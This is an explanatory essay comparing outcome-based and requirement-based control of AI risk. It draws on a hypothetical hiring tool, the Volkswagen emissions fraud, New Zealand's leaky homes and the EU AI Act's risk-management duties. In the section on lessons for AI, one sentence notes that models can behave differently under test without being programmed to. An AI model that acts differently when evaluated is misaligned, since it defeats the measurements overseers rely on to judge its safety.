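# Outcome-based and requirement-based control of AI risk, and how firms decide which impacts are acceptable

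## The two approaches and the words they use

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) control its risks in two broad ways. In *requirement-based control*, they meet fixed rules about design, testing, documents or process. In *outcome-based control*, they name the harms to prevent and leave open how to prevent them. Most real arrangements mix the two. Outcome-based control also requires people to judge how much harm, and of what kind, is acceptable in a particular use, a judgement that a checklist lets them avoid. The vocabulary comes mostly from safety law and software engineering, where the same words have had several meanings.

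### One hiring tool, two tests

Suppose an employer buys an AI tool that reads job applications and ranks them. A thousand people apply for a batch of posts, half of them women and half men, and recruiters interview the hundred at the top of the list. (The case and its numbers are invented; real hiring law has its own tests.)

The employer begins with three requirements. The vendor must document the data it used to train the tool, an auditor must examine the tool every year, and a recruiter must review each ranking before any rejections go out. The vendor documents the data fully and accurately, showing that they consist of twelve years of the employer's own hiring decisions. The auditor confirms that the tool works as described. A recruiter reads each list and approves it. The tool meets all three requirements but still puts 70 men and 30 women in the top hundred, so 14% of the men and 6%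 of the women get an interview.

The tool learned to favour men from past recruiters' decisions. Nobody has cheated, and none of the three requirements obliges anyone to count how many men and women get through. Coglianese and Crum's *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025) describes a similar case at Amazon, which abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm that recommended men disproportionately because its training data came from a heavily male pool of applicants. A stricter requirement would not necessarily have helped. The paper gives the example of a ban on racial variables. A model can still discriminate through zip codes that correlate with race, and a blunt ban may even stop developers from finding the problem.

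Suppose the employer replaces the three requirements with a limit on results. In each hiring round, no group's selection rate may fall below three quarters of the highest group's rate. The tool fails because 6% is only 43% of 14%. The vendor retrains it, and the new version puts 52 men and 48 women in the top hundred. The selection rates are now 10.4% and 9.6%, a ratio of 92%, so the tool passes. But the vendor kept no record of the new training data, no auditor has seen this version, and rejections go out without a recruiter looking at them, so the tool would fail all three of the earlier requirements.

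Those failures matter even though the rates are level. Without records, nobody can tell why they are level or whether they will stay level with different applicants. The limit also covers only the harm the employer thought to name. A lottery would probably pass it, and so would a tool that marked down men and women alike for gaps in employment caused by illness.

### The vocabulary of risk

A *use case* is a particular job given to an AI system, with its users, setting and degree of autonomy. Ranking applications for recruiters who then decide and rejecting applicants with no recruiter involved are different use cases, even if the same software does both. *Capability* means what a system can do when someone tries to get the best performance from it, whether or not it is meant to do it. For example, the model in a hiring tool may be able to guess an applicant's age from the wording of a CV,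 even though the tool wasn't bought for that purpose.

A *hazard* is a source of possible harm, here the skewed record of past decisions. The *harm* is the damage itself, here a qualified woman losing an interview she should have had. A hazard can exist for years without harming anyone, for instance if the employer never switches the tool on. *Likelihood* is how probable the harm is over a stated period or number of uses. *Severity* is how bad the harm would be, which depends on how many people it affects, how deeply, and whether anyone can put it right.

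Risk combines likelihood and severity. In *Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2003) describe risk assessment as determining the probability and consequences of an undesirable event. The crudest way to combine the two is to multiply them. If the employer's analysts estimate a 40% chance that the tool disadvantages women in a given round, and expect women to lose 20 interviews when it does, the average loss is 0.4 × 20, or eight interviews per round. This is the *inherent risk*, the risk of the use before safeguards are counted.

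A *mitigation* is any measure that makes a harm less likely, smaller or easier to catch. The employer might have the vendor rebalance the training data, have recruiters read a sample of low-ranked applications, and calculate selection rates after every round. If these steps cut the chance to 10% and the loss to 10 interviews, the average loss falls to one interview per round. The *residual risk* is the risk that remains after mitigation.

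Whether one lost interview per round is tolerable depends on the *acceptable band*, the range of impact within which a use may proceed. Suppose the employer sets the ceiling at two lost interviews per round and the floor at one every five rounds. Above the ceiling, the tool may not run. Below the floor, nobody need do more to reduce the risk. At one lost interview per round, the tool may run while the employer keeps looking for reasonable improvements. The employer cannot derive these limits from analysis alone. Coglianese and Nash, summarising a workshop of regulators and researchers, likewise report that policymakers who have run their predictive models must still decide how much safety to require.

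Multiplying also hides the difference between a rare large loss and a steady small one. A 2% chance of a round in which women lose 50 interviews averages out at one per round too, but an employer might reasonably refuse that risk and accept the steady loss. Coglianese and Nash make a related distinction between rare disasters, such as a nuclear meltdown, and frequent smaller harms, such as food-borne illness, and expect the standards for them to differ in important ways.

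### Four kinds of rule

The split between requirements and outcomes is too coarse to describe actual rules. A US National Academies committee proposed a finer classification in a 2018 report on dangerous industries such as pipelines and offshore drilling. The report's chapter on definitions, *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, makes two distinctions. A rule can command an action (a means) or a result (an end). It can also address one link in the chain of causes (micro) or the ultimate problem (macro). Combining these distinctions gives four kinds of rule, set out here with the hiring tool added.

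| Kind of rule | The committee's term | Example from safety law | For the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed means | Micro-means | Install a particular type of valve | Strip names and postcodes from applications before ranking |
| Required performance | Micro-ends | Show that everyone can leave a building within a set time | Keep the gap between groups under a set size on a standard file of sample applications |
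| Required management process | Macro-means | Analyse risks and run a safety management programme | Study how the tool could discriminate, write a plan, revise it yearly |
| Liability after harm | Macro-ends | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards, or face penalties | Compensate applicants whom the tool has unlawfully rejected |

The last kind includes "general duties", which are broad obligations to avoid a harm, without a list of precautions to take. These duties can still change behaviour. The committee gives the example of the small sign that cleaners put out on a wet floor, which fear of liability can prompt even when no rule requires it.

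Management rules are the hardest to classify, but they belong to requirement-based control because a firm complies by carrying out the required process, whatever harm follows. As the National Academies committee points out, they prescribe how firms manage themselves, although people often contrast them with prescriptive rules because they let a firm choose its own technology. According to The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017), people also sometimes mislabel them as performance-based. The required process may well consist of identifying harms and working to prevent them, so a regulator can require a firm to use outcome-based control internally.

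Sources also differ on which rules count as "outcome-based." Coglianese and Nash use "outcome" for required performance, writing that a performance standard "specifies the outcome required" and leaves the measures to the firm. The National Academies committee, matching common labels to its four kinds of regulation, groups "outcome-based regulation" with liability and general duties, and lists "performance-based regulation" under both required performance and management process. In *Coglianese NAS Regulatory Design Presentation*, a set of slides on the same framework, Coglianese distinguishes more strictly between performance rules, which mandate outputs at points along the causal path, and general duties and liability, which mandate outcomes that avoid the ultimate problem.

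Outcomes and requirements can each be specific or vague. The employer's three-quarters limit is an exact outcome, while "keep adequate records" is a vague requirement. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) places principles and rules at opposite ends of a spectrum. An example of a principle is "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", where *frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. An example of a rule is that developers must test for dangerous capabilities using a set protocol.

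### Why a test score is not an outcome

The difference between outputs and outcomes matters most where a rule requires a certain test score. The score is a *proxy*, a measurable substitute for a harm that people cannot measure directly, so a product can score well while the harm continues.

Car airbags are a good example. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) describes a US crash test that used dummies the size of an average man. Manufacturers built airbags that deployed at speeds suited to a man of that size but not to a small woman. Regulators later added dummies of other sizes. The airbag makers had met the standard honestly, whereas Volkswagen programmed its diesel engines to run cleanly in the emissions test and pollute more on the road.

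The hiring tool could go wrong in either of these ways. It might treat men and women alike on the standard file of sample applications but differently in a live round, because real applicants write differently from the people in the file. Or the vendor might tune the tool to score well on the file. A rule that requires a certain score on the file is therefore a requirement about a proxy. It may be sensible, but meeting it does not show that the outcome is good.

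Counting selection rates among real applicants comes much closer to measuring the harm, since it records what happened to them. But equal rates do not prove that the right people got interviews, and measures differ in how close they come to the harm. Coglianese and Nash give the example of two railway rules. One requires that plants beside the track not become a fire hazard, and the other requires that they be at least three feet away. They class both as performance standards, the first loose and the second tight. An inspector can check the second with a tape measure, but only because it regulates the plants' distance from the track instead of the fire hazard itself.

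An inspector can measure smoke from a chimney continuously, but Coglianese and Nash note that for rare and catastrophic events, regulators have to predict performance from models. The worst harms that people fear from frontier AI are events of this kind, and company frameworks for frontier AI models rely heavily on capability tests.

### Where the contrast comes from

Coglianese and Nash trace rules about results to the Code of Hammurabi, an ancient Babylonian collection of laws. Builders had to make a house's walls solid and a ship watertight, but could use any method.

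The turning point in modern British safety law was a 1972 report by a committee under Lord Robens, the head of the National Coal Board. Around 1,000 people a year were dying at work. The law consisted of nine main groups of statutes and nearly 500 subordinate instruments, much of it about machine guards, ventilation and lighting. Yet *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022) reports that in five out of six accidents that employers reported under the Factories Act, nobody had broken any specific rule. Perfect compliance would apparently not have prevented most of those accidents, although the figure is weaker evidence against detailed rules than it looks, because it leaves out accidents that the rules had already prevented.

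The report led to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. A UK Parliament briefing cites a safety consultant, John Shattock, who describes the spirit of the Act as goal-setting. He says it made employers, and to some extent employees, responsible for a safe environment and supported them with codes of practice. In the United States, a 1993 executive order directed federal agencies to specify performance objectives rather than behaviour wherever feasible.

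Software engineers arrived at a similar contrast for commercial reasons. In *It Takes Three to Tango* (2018), Bosch, Olsson and Crnkovic drew on years of work with online companies and with makers of vehicles, telecom equipment and other hardware. In *requirement-driven development*, which dominated among the hardware makers, product managers write a specification and the team builds to it. In *outcome-driven development*, more common among the online companies, the team is given a number to improve, such as the share of visitors who buy something, and tests different designs on live customers to see which one improves it. Their third approach, in which a system learns its behaviour from data, concerns how developers build software more than how they judge it. They recommend requirement-driven development for well-understood features, including those that regulation demands, and outcome-driven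 development where nobody yet knows what will work.

For Bosch and colleagues, outcomes are business results. A team could cause harm while meeting its target for clicks, so anyone who uses the method for risk control has to change the target from increasing a number to limiting a harm.

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, has applied the contrast to AI ethics. In *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (2021), Qinghua Lu, Liming Zhu, Xiwei Xu and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers and concluded that developers should integrate the two approaches. They too distinguish outcomes from outputs, such as a model's accuracy. CSIRO's *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) collects "patterns", a software term for reusable solutions to common problems. On the requirements side, it recommends putting each ethical requirement into a verifiable form, with criteria for accepting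 the result. Another CSIRO pattern, *Integration of requirement-driven and outcome-driven development*, covers every stage of a system's life. According to CSIRO, it lowers ethical risk because developers explicitly aim for ethical outcomes and "not just requirements", but it takes extra effort because the process is more complex. For the hiring tool, that would mean keeping the data records, the audit and the recruiter's review, but also counting selection rates after every round and treating a bad count as a defect even when the paperwork is in order.

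## When to control outcomes and when to set requirements

An employer that uses both approaches for one hiring system still has to choose between them for each harm. It might control unequal selection rates by measuring them after every hiring round, but control leaks of applicants' personal data by requiring encryption, because counting leaks afterwards would be too late to help. Most research on this choice concerns governments and the firms they regulate, but much of it also applies inside a firm, where a risk committee or an internal auditor takes the regulator's place.

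### Six questions

Above all, outcome-based control depends on being able to measure harm before it becomes serious, so that the firm can correct course. An employer using the hiring tool can see a skewed selection rate after one round, but the first clear measurement of a nuclear reactor's failure may be the meltdown. Some harms also cannot be counted at all. Kaminski warns in *Regulating the Risks of AI* that risk regulation works best on problems that are easy to quantify and tends to hide other problems and the people who suffer them. For example, a selection rate does not measure what it is like to be turned down by software without an explanation. Requiring the employer to give reasons would address that harm more directly than tracking a number.

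Reversibility matters because people who control outcomes learn partly from failures. An employer that finds a skewed hiring round can reopen it and interview the women it missed. If nobody can undo the harm, it makes more sense to require precautions, even crude ones that are sometimes unnecessary.

Controlling an outcome also requires knowing who is responsible for it. An employer is responsible for its own selection rates, but for many harms, several parties could be responsible. Coglianese and Crum describe a London coroner's finding that social media contributed to the suicide of a 14-year-old girl, who had seen recommended content about suicide and self-harm on several platforms. They note that it is hard to establish a precise cause in any individual case. A regulator would find it almost impossible to enforce a limit on the number of suicides a platform may cause, but it could enforce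 a rule about what platforms recommend to children.

Fixed requirements are harder to justify when uses vary widely, because a rule that suits one use may be pointless or harmful in another. Coglianese and Crum give examples of AI tools that range from detecting skin cancer to recommending films, and it is hard to think of a useful design rule that covers both. When the use is narrow, one rule can work for everyone. For example, Coglianese and Crum think it is reasonable to expect an AI-assisted braking system to pass the same test as any other brakes.

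The choice also depends on who knows how to prevent the harm. Schuett and colleagues advise regulators to prescribe a behaviour only when it is clear that the behaviour would reduce the risk. US guidance for biological laboratories even specifies where to put hand-washing sinks, which is reasonable because people know how infections spread. If the firm knows much more than the regulator, it is better for the regulator to let the firm choose how to prevent the harm. But a firm that knows how to prevent harm may not want to pay for it, and Schuett and colleagues concede that poor incentives are a problem for both principles and rules. Such a firm may interpret a principle in its own favour or look for loopholes in a rule.

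Finally, an outcome limit does little unless someone independent can check the result, because otherwise it depends on trusting the firm. Requirements are usually easier to check. Police can measure whether a driver kept to 70 miles an hour, but they have to judge case by case whether a speed was "reasonable". Where nobody independent can check the outcome, a cruder requirement that outsiders can inspect may protect people better.

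The answers often conflict. Frontier AI's uses vary enormously and developers know the most about how to control its risks, which favours letting them choose the means. But the worst harms might be irreversible and outsiders would struggle to measure them in advance, which favours requirements. Much of the theoretical dispute is about how to handle this conflict.

### Governing a technology that nobody fully understands

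Schuett and colleagues would start with principles for frontier AI and add rules later. Their main example of a principle, that developers should reduce risks to an acceptable level, is a loosely specified outcome. They worry that a detailed rule written too early would require the wrong thing. As of 2024, they judged that experts disagreed widely about which safeguards suited which dangerous capabilities, that nobody had settled the best way to test for those capabilities, and that companies held most of the expertise. A fixed protocol would also discourage companies from looking for a better one.

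The proposal is less permissive than it sounds because it combines principles with close supervision. A developer might have to submit a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. Regulators would need access to information and the power to correct bad practice, and some might work permanently in developers' offices. Governments would urgently need to build expertise. Some rules could apply from the start, such as a list of the information that developers must report about their models, and more would follow as good practice becomes established.

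The proposal rests on seven stated assumptions. The most questionable is that regulators are better placed to judge a company's safety practices than to write detailed rules for them. A regulator who doesn't know what would make a model safe may also not recognize a bad argument that it is safe. Still, expert work is often easier to judge than to write rules for, and regulators can hire outside specialists. Schuett and colleagues accept that more detailed rules might be better if their assumptions fail, for instance if adequate safety measures already exist and policymakers can write them down.

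American nuclear regulation instead began with specific requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after it became clear that the requirements had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island and yet were, in many people's view, too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues explain why AI might need the opposite order. AI companies know more than regulators, whereas nuclear regulators initially knew more than industry because the US military had developed the technology.

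Coglianese and Crum distrust fixed rules mainly because AI is so varied and changes so fast. They compare such rules to guardrails, which keep traffic on a road already mapped, and propose "leashes" instead. A leash is a required management process in which a firm must document what its system is for, work out how it could fail and whom it could harm, test it (perhaps by having people attack it), act on the findings and then repeat the cycle. Auditors or regulators inspect the work. They prefer this process to a regulator's limit on results, which they consider difficult for AI because the outputs of concern can be too many to list, too hard to define or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor.

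Coglianese and Crum leave room for fixed rules on well-understood problems. For example, a regulator might require a chatbot to respond to a request for self-harm instructions with information about a crisis line. They also admit that firms can "go through the motions", producing plans that nobody uses. In one of their examples, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was crossing a dark street in Arizona in 2018. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never settled on a classification for her. The human whose job was to take over was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. That may be true, but the car already had a human overseer, and requiring oversight achieves little unless someone checks that the overseer is paying attention.

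In *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies*, Wu and Liu (2023) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about immature technology. They sort technologies into three stages. In the "art" stage, engineers work by trial and error, as the builders of early aircraft did. In the "craft" stage, engineers have methods that work but don't fully know why they work. In the "science" stage, they understand and control the whole process, as in semiconductor manufacturing. Wu and Liu would prescribe the technology itself at the art stage, require good management at the craft stage and regulate performance only at the science stage. They label performance-based regulation of an "art" a "Disaster". They place driverless cars in the craft stage and foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses, in the art stage.

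Their reason is that performance rules need agreed standards, without which they may be little better than no rules. This is a serious objection to simply telling firms to keep frontier models acceptably safe, since that instruction binds nobody until there is a way to tell whether a model meets it. Their remedy is weaker, because prescribing the technology requires the regulator to know which technology works, and at the art stage nobody does. Their main historical example is the catalytic converter, which they say US regulators made compulsory to cut car exhaust by 90%. But a 90% cut is a target for results, and The Regulatory Review treats car emission limits as a classic performance standard, so the example gives at best mixed support for prescribing devices.

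Wu and Liu also warn against relying on leading firms to manage foundation models while those firms are still inventing the technology. They expect the firms to shape the rules in their own favour and squeeze out competitors. The auditors Coglianese and Crum describe would reduce that danger only if they were independent of the firms.

Howell raises a deeper objection in *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), an essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. To manage a harm, people must be able to define it, detect it and design a way to prevent or reduce it. Large language models have so many uses, and developers understand so little about why they produce particular outputs, that nobody can list all the harms beforehand. At best, firms manage the harms they have already met, such as bias and inaccuracy. The essay borrows the economist Frank Knight's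 distinction between risk, where people can estimate the odds, and uncertainty, where they can't. Under uncertainty, somebody has to judge whether to release the system by comparing the worst that could follow from releasing it with the worst that could follow from withholding it, including the lost benefits.

Naming harms can be useful even though, as Howell rightly says, no list of them is complete. Firms and governments can name many of the catastrophes they fear, such as AI help with biological weapons, even if they cannot put a probability on them. Some precautions, such as releasing a system to a few users first, watching for trouble and keeping the ability to withdraw it, also work against harms that nobody has named. They help only if the harms appear gradually and the developer can still stop them. For sudden and irreversible harms, Howell's conclusion seems correct, and the decision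 becomes a judgement about whether to release the system. Kaminski similarly complains that risk regulation tends to fix a technology so that people can use it, when sometimes they might do better not to.

### New Zealand's leaky homes

On 1 January 1993, a performance-based building code replaced New Zealand's prescriptive standards. According to Layton, in *Regulating the Building Industry*, the change was meant to help the economy by encouraging innovation and efficiency in the building sector. Builders gained more freedom over how to make a house weathertight, and many of the houses they built leaked.

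The scale is still uncertain. PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that between 22,000 and 89,000 dwellings were affected, according to a government fact sheet published by the news site Scoop. Its consensus forecast was 42,000, or about one in eight of the homes built between 1992 and 2005. Only about 3,500 had been repaired in some way. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) gives the same firm's estimate of the financial liability, NZ$11.3 billion, and reports that many people regard the episode as a standard example of how not to do performance-based regulation.

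Most of the six questions had discouraging answers here. Looking at a new house doesn't reveal whether its walls will keep water out, and damp can spread behind cladding for years before anyone notices. Repairs are expensive, and an owner who finds rot may have to work out whether to blame the designer, the builder, the maker of the cladding or the council that approved the work. The regulators had set a standard for results without a good way to find out whether buildings met it. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* points to local authorities that ran the system separately, with weak feedback about what was going wrong. Its diagnosis resembles Howell's and is based on a real failure. The people who designed the scheme underestimated how uncertain its results were, and neither insurance nor the right to sue for damages led anyone to identify and price the main causes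 of leaks in time. Nobody had been counting the leaky homes, so even the official estimate from 2009, sixteen years after the code took effect, spans a factor of four.

New Zealand seems to have let builders try new methods before it had a reliable way to find out which ones failed. The case does not prove that the old standards would have kept the houses dry, since there is no comparison case, and The Regulatory Review says only that the performance-based approach contributed to the crisis. According to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, the system that replaced the failed one in 2004 was still performance-based but more conservative.

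### Cars that recognised the test

Car exhaust is much easier to measure than damp inside a wall, so it ought to suit a limit on results. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports on-road exhaust measurements by engineers at West Virginia University. They fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them over five routes in California, covering highways, city streets and hills. They also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Two of the cars also went through the official test cycle in a state laboratory.

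On the five routes, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, which contribute to ozone pollution. Another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third stayed at or below the limit except on hills, where it emitted about ten times the limit. Yet the two worst cars passed easily in the laboratory, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre against a limit of about 0.043.

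The road tests began with warm engines, which normally pollute less than cold ones, so cold starts cannot explain the gap. Thompson and colleagues tested only three cars and confined their conclusions to those three. They did not name the manufacturers or accuse anyone of cheating. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two worst as Volkswagens. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) attributes the high emissions to Volkswagen software that detected when a car was being tested. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 vehicles sold in the United States had this software, and some emitted up to 40 times the limit in normal driving. Volkswagen agreed in 2017 to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

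The EPA had seen a similar case in the 1990s, which Coglianese and Nash describe in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*. Makers of heavy truck engines programmed the engines to pass a laboratory test at set speeds and loads, then burn fuel differently on long drives. The trucks released more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths. The manufacturers denied breaking the rule against cheating devices and settled for $83 million. Even after that case, nobody uncovered Volkswagen's software for nearly seven years.

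Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen case to show how firms exploit loopholes in specific rules, while The Regulatory Review presents it as a failure of performance-based regulation. Both descriptions fit, because the law set a limit on results but regulators checked compliance with a fixed procedure, which the company met. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* distinguishes outright evasion like this from "teaching to the test", in which a firm satisfies the letter of a standard at the expense of its purpose.

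An additional requirement would not have solved the problem by itself, because Volkswagen was already breaking a law that banned devices that defeat emission controls. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, commissioned a study that measured exhaust on real roads, and three cars were enough to reveal the discrepancy. A week after formally accusing the company, the EPA announced that it would screen for such devices in future. The episode is therefore strong evidence against trusting a predictable test, but much weaker evidence against controlling outcomes, since measuring the outcome exposed the fraud.

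### Plans to prevent pollution

Studies of required planning have found some encouraging results. Several US states passed laws requiring firms to plan how they will prevent pollution. Coglianese and Crum cite a 2007 study by Bennear that linked these laws to lower toxic air pollution there. They also cite a 2017 study by Minor and Parrett, in which foodborne illness fell after US regulators required food-safety planning. The pollution laws require firms only to study their own processes and write a plan, but apparently enough firms then found changes worth making.

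Neither result is conclusive. States that choose to pass planning laws may also do more for clean air in other ways, so a researcher has to separate the law's effect from the effects of other differences between states. Illness can also fall after a new rule for unrelated reasons. The averages don't show how many firms wrote a plan but didn't follow it. In *Regulatory regimes and accountability*, May (2007) looked at building and fire safety, food safety and nuclear plants, where regulators had moved from prescribing actions to regulating systems or results. He found gaps in accountability that could weaken the regulation and let industry influence it in subtle ways.

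Still, the pollution study is the best support here for Coglianese and Crum's proposal, because factories, like AI systems, differ too much to all follow one set of instructions. The study also needed records of the pollution itself, because nobody could have told from the plans alone whether they made any difference.

### What carries over to AI

Of the lessons from these cases, the need for independent measurement in real use applies most clearly to AI. New Zealand lacked it, and in the Volkswagen case it came late and from outside government. Someone other than the AI developer should be able to count what happens to real applicants or road users, as well as see test scores. Predictable tests may be even more dangerous for AI, since models can behave differently under test without anyone having programmed them to.

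Some AI systems are harder to measure than car exhaust. The West Virginia team could buy instruments, test cars on the road and compare the readings with a legal limit in grams per kilometre. Driverless cars can be assessed in a fairly similar way, because crashes and miles can be counted. Frontier models are harder to assess because their possible harms have no common unit, and outside researchers may need the developer's permission to examine them properly.

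Software is easier to change than a house or a car. The EPA approved its first repair for some of the Volkswagens in January 2017, more than a year after accusing the company, and was still approving others in July 2018. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every user at once, so it can quickly correct some harms that would take longer to fix in other industries. But such changes can also quickly make an auditor's approval out of date. And once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people can keep copies that the developer cannot recall or repair.

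Firms' incentives also differ. A factory that plans to use less of a toxic chemical may save money on buying and disposing of it, so the required plan can pay for itself. An AI developer that finds a danger may have to delay a release and give its competitors an advantage. Planning rules could therefore be less effective for AI than they were for pollution, unless outsiders read the plans and can act on them. New Zealand's experience also suggests caution about leaving the problem to insurers and courts, which did not identify the causes of leaks until many people had bought leaky homes.

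### Choosing for four uses

The table below applies the six questions to four uses. The ordinary failures of a retail recommender, which suggests products to online shoppers, are minor and easy to see, so the shop can mostly monitor results. It would still need a fixed rule or two for rare serious cases, such as suggesting dangerous items to children. For the hiring tool, an outcome limit suits unequal selection rates, but the tool also needs records and a right to an explanation to address harms those rates don't measure.

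There are good reasons to use every method for the driverless car. Engineers know how to test brakes, so a fixed test makes sense there. Nobody can prescribe how software should handle every street, so the manufacturer has to manage that risk and show how it does so. Crash rates then measure its success, although it takes a great many miles to establish that the rate of fatal crashes is low.

The frontier model is the hardest case, and the last column is more debatable than the others. Everyday errors call for the same treatment as in narrower products. For catastrophic harms, a limit on results cannot rely on feedback, and detailed technical rules would probably be wrong or become outdated. That leaves a required process in which the developer names the harms, argues that it has controlled them, and convinces outsiders who can refuse approval. Schuett and colleagues would accept much of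 that, as would Coglianese and Crum. Wu and Liu's objection still applies, because the outsiders need a standard for judging the argument.

| Question | Retail recommender | Hiring tool | Driverless car | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone measure the harm before it is serious? | Yes, from returns and complaints | Mostly, from selection rates in each round | Partly, since minor crashes are more common than deadly ones | Yes for everyday errors, no for catastrophes |
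| Is it reversible? | Usually | Partly, if the employer reopens the round | No, for deaths and serious injuries | No, for catastrophes or published weights |
| Can anyone trace it to one firm? | Yes, the shop | Mostly, though employer and vendor may blame each other | Usually, from the car's records | Often not, with a developer, an app maker and a user involved |
| Do uses differ widely? | Little | Somewhat, by job and employer | Somewhat, by road and weather | Enormously |
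| Who knows most about the means? | The shop | The vendor, with the employer | The manufacturer, though regulators know how to test brakes | The developer, whose knowledge is incomplete |
| Can an outsider check the result? | Easily | Yes, with data on applicants | Yes, with crash reports and mileage | Only in part |
| Main form of control | Watch results, with a few fixed rules for rare serious harms | Limit on selection rates, plus records and explanations | Fixed tests for parts, required safety management, and limits on crash rates | Required process with outside review and power to refuse release, plus a few fixed rules |

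## What fixed requirements demand and what they leave to judgement

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is one of the most detailed sets of AI requirements any government has written. It bans a few practices and places heavy duties on the *providers* of "high-risk" systems, meaning the firms that develop them and put them on the market. High-risk systems include software that helps decide who gets a job, a university place or a loan. Providers must follow detailed rules about what to do and record, but they largely judge for themselves how much risk may remain. The newer rules for frontier models are similar in this respect.

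### A hiring tool under the AI Act

If the vendor of the hiring tool wants to sell it in Europe, its main duties before the sale come from Articles 9 to 15 of the Act.

| Article | What the vendor must do | What it has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and test the tool | Which measurements to use, what counts as a pass, and what remaining risk is acceptable |
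| 10, data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for bias in them | How representative is sufficient |
| 11, documentation | Write a technical file and keep it up to date | Little |
| 12, logs | Build the tool so that it records events automatically | Which events would help to trace a problem |
| 13, instructions | Explain the tool's purpose, accuracy and known limits to employers | How much an employer needs to know |
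| 14, human oversight | Make sure that a person can understand, override and stop the tool | Which oversight measures suit the tool |
| 15, accuracy and security | Reach an appropriate level of both, and declare the accuracy | What level is appropriate |

The technical file comes closest to a checklist, because an annex to the Act lists its contents. For other requirements, the vendor has to work out what words such as "sufficiently" and "appropriate" mean for software that ranks job applicants. It has to keep doing so after the sale, since Recital 65 describes risk management as a continuous process covering the system's whole life.

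These duties go further than the employer's three original requirements. Article 10 requires the vendor to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, which should be easy to find in twelve years of skewed hiring decisions. But no article sets a minimum ratio between the selection rates of men and women. If the vendor brings those rates from 14% and 6% to 11% and 9% and records its reasons for stopping there, the Act provides no figure for judging whether it stopped too early.

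Article 9 requires the vendor to choose its measurements and thresholds before it tests. The vendor therefore can't set a threshold after seeing the results, but it can still choose a measurement that makes its tool look good. For example, a tool tested only for equal selection rates could pass even if it wrongly rejected qualified women more often than qualified men. Using several measurements for each harm would make this harder.

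The vendor of a hiring tool also checks its own compliance. It signs a declaration and registers the tool in an EU database without outside approval, whereas New York City's hiring-audit law requires an independent auditor. European regulators can ask for the technical file later and fine the vendor if it has broken the rules. They will find it much easier to show that a log is missing than that the vendor misjudged what level of accuracy was appropriate.

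### How much reduction is enough

Schuett, in *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, calls Article 9 the Act's key provision on risk management. Article 9(5) is the closest the high-risk rules come to outcome-based control. It requires the provider to take measures until the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, is "judged to be acceptable". The Act gives no number or formula for this judgement and doesn't specify who makes it. In practice the provider judges first, and a regulator or court may disagree later.

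The judgement about the whole system is especially difficult because there is no agreed way to add up harms as different as a lost interview and a leak of personal data, and because reducing one harm can increase another. For example, to find out whether the tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, the vendor may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which puts their privacy at risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, addresses part of this conflict by letting providers use such sensitive data to find and correct bias, but only if other data, such as artificial records, would not be adequate. Providers must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The vendor still has to decide how much bias is worth correcting.

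Lawyers also disagree about how much a provider must do to reduce risks. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the Act required providers to reduce them "as far as possible" through design and development. Read literally, this would oblige a provider to adopt any design change that reduced risk, whatever it cost. The final text requires reduction "in as far as technically feasible" and leaves open whether providers may take cost into account.

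The difference could be large. Suppose the vendor has already reduced the harm to an average of one lost interview per hiring round and is considering two more design changes. One costs €1,000 per round and would save half an interview. The other, a separate model for every type of job, costs €20,000 per round and would save a further 0.3 of an interview. If the vendor values a lost interview at €5,000, the cheap change is worth €2,500 and the expensive one €1,500. Under a standard of reasonable reduction, it would make only the cheap change. Under "as far as possible", it would make both. (The figures are invented, and the €5,000 is the most doubtful of them, because it puts a price on not being discriminated against.)

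Supporters of the stricter reading can point out that "technically feasible" refers to technology, not money, and that the final text leaves out an explicit test of reasonableness that the European Parliament proposed for this paragraph. In favour of the more lenient reading, the final text drops the phrase "as far as possible", and one of the Act's stated aims is to support innovation. Other paragraphs of Article 9 limit the provider's task to risks that it can "reasonably" reduce through design or information, and call for "an appropriate balance" in choosing measures.

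A related dispute is whether a system's usefulness can justify more risk. If so, a provider could accept a higher residual risk in software that detects cancer than in software that allocates staff bonuses. EU medical device law expressly provides for weighing risks against benefits to patients. The legal scholar Ebers argues that the AI Act does not allow this weighing, because it regulates risks and has little to do with benefits. Others think the word "acceptable" is broad enough to take benefits into account.

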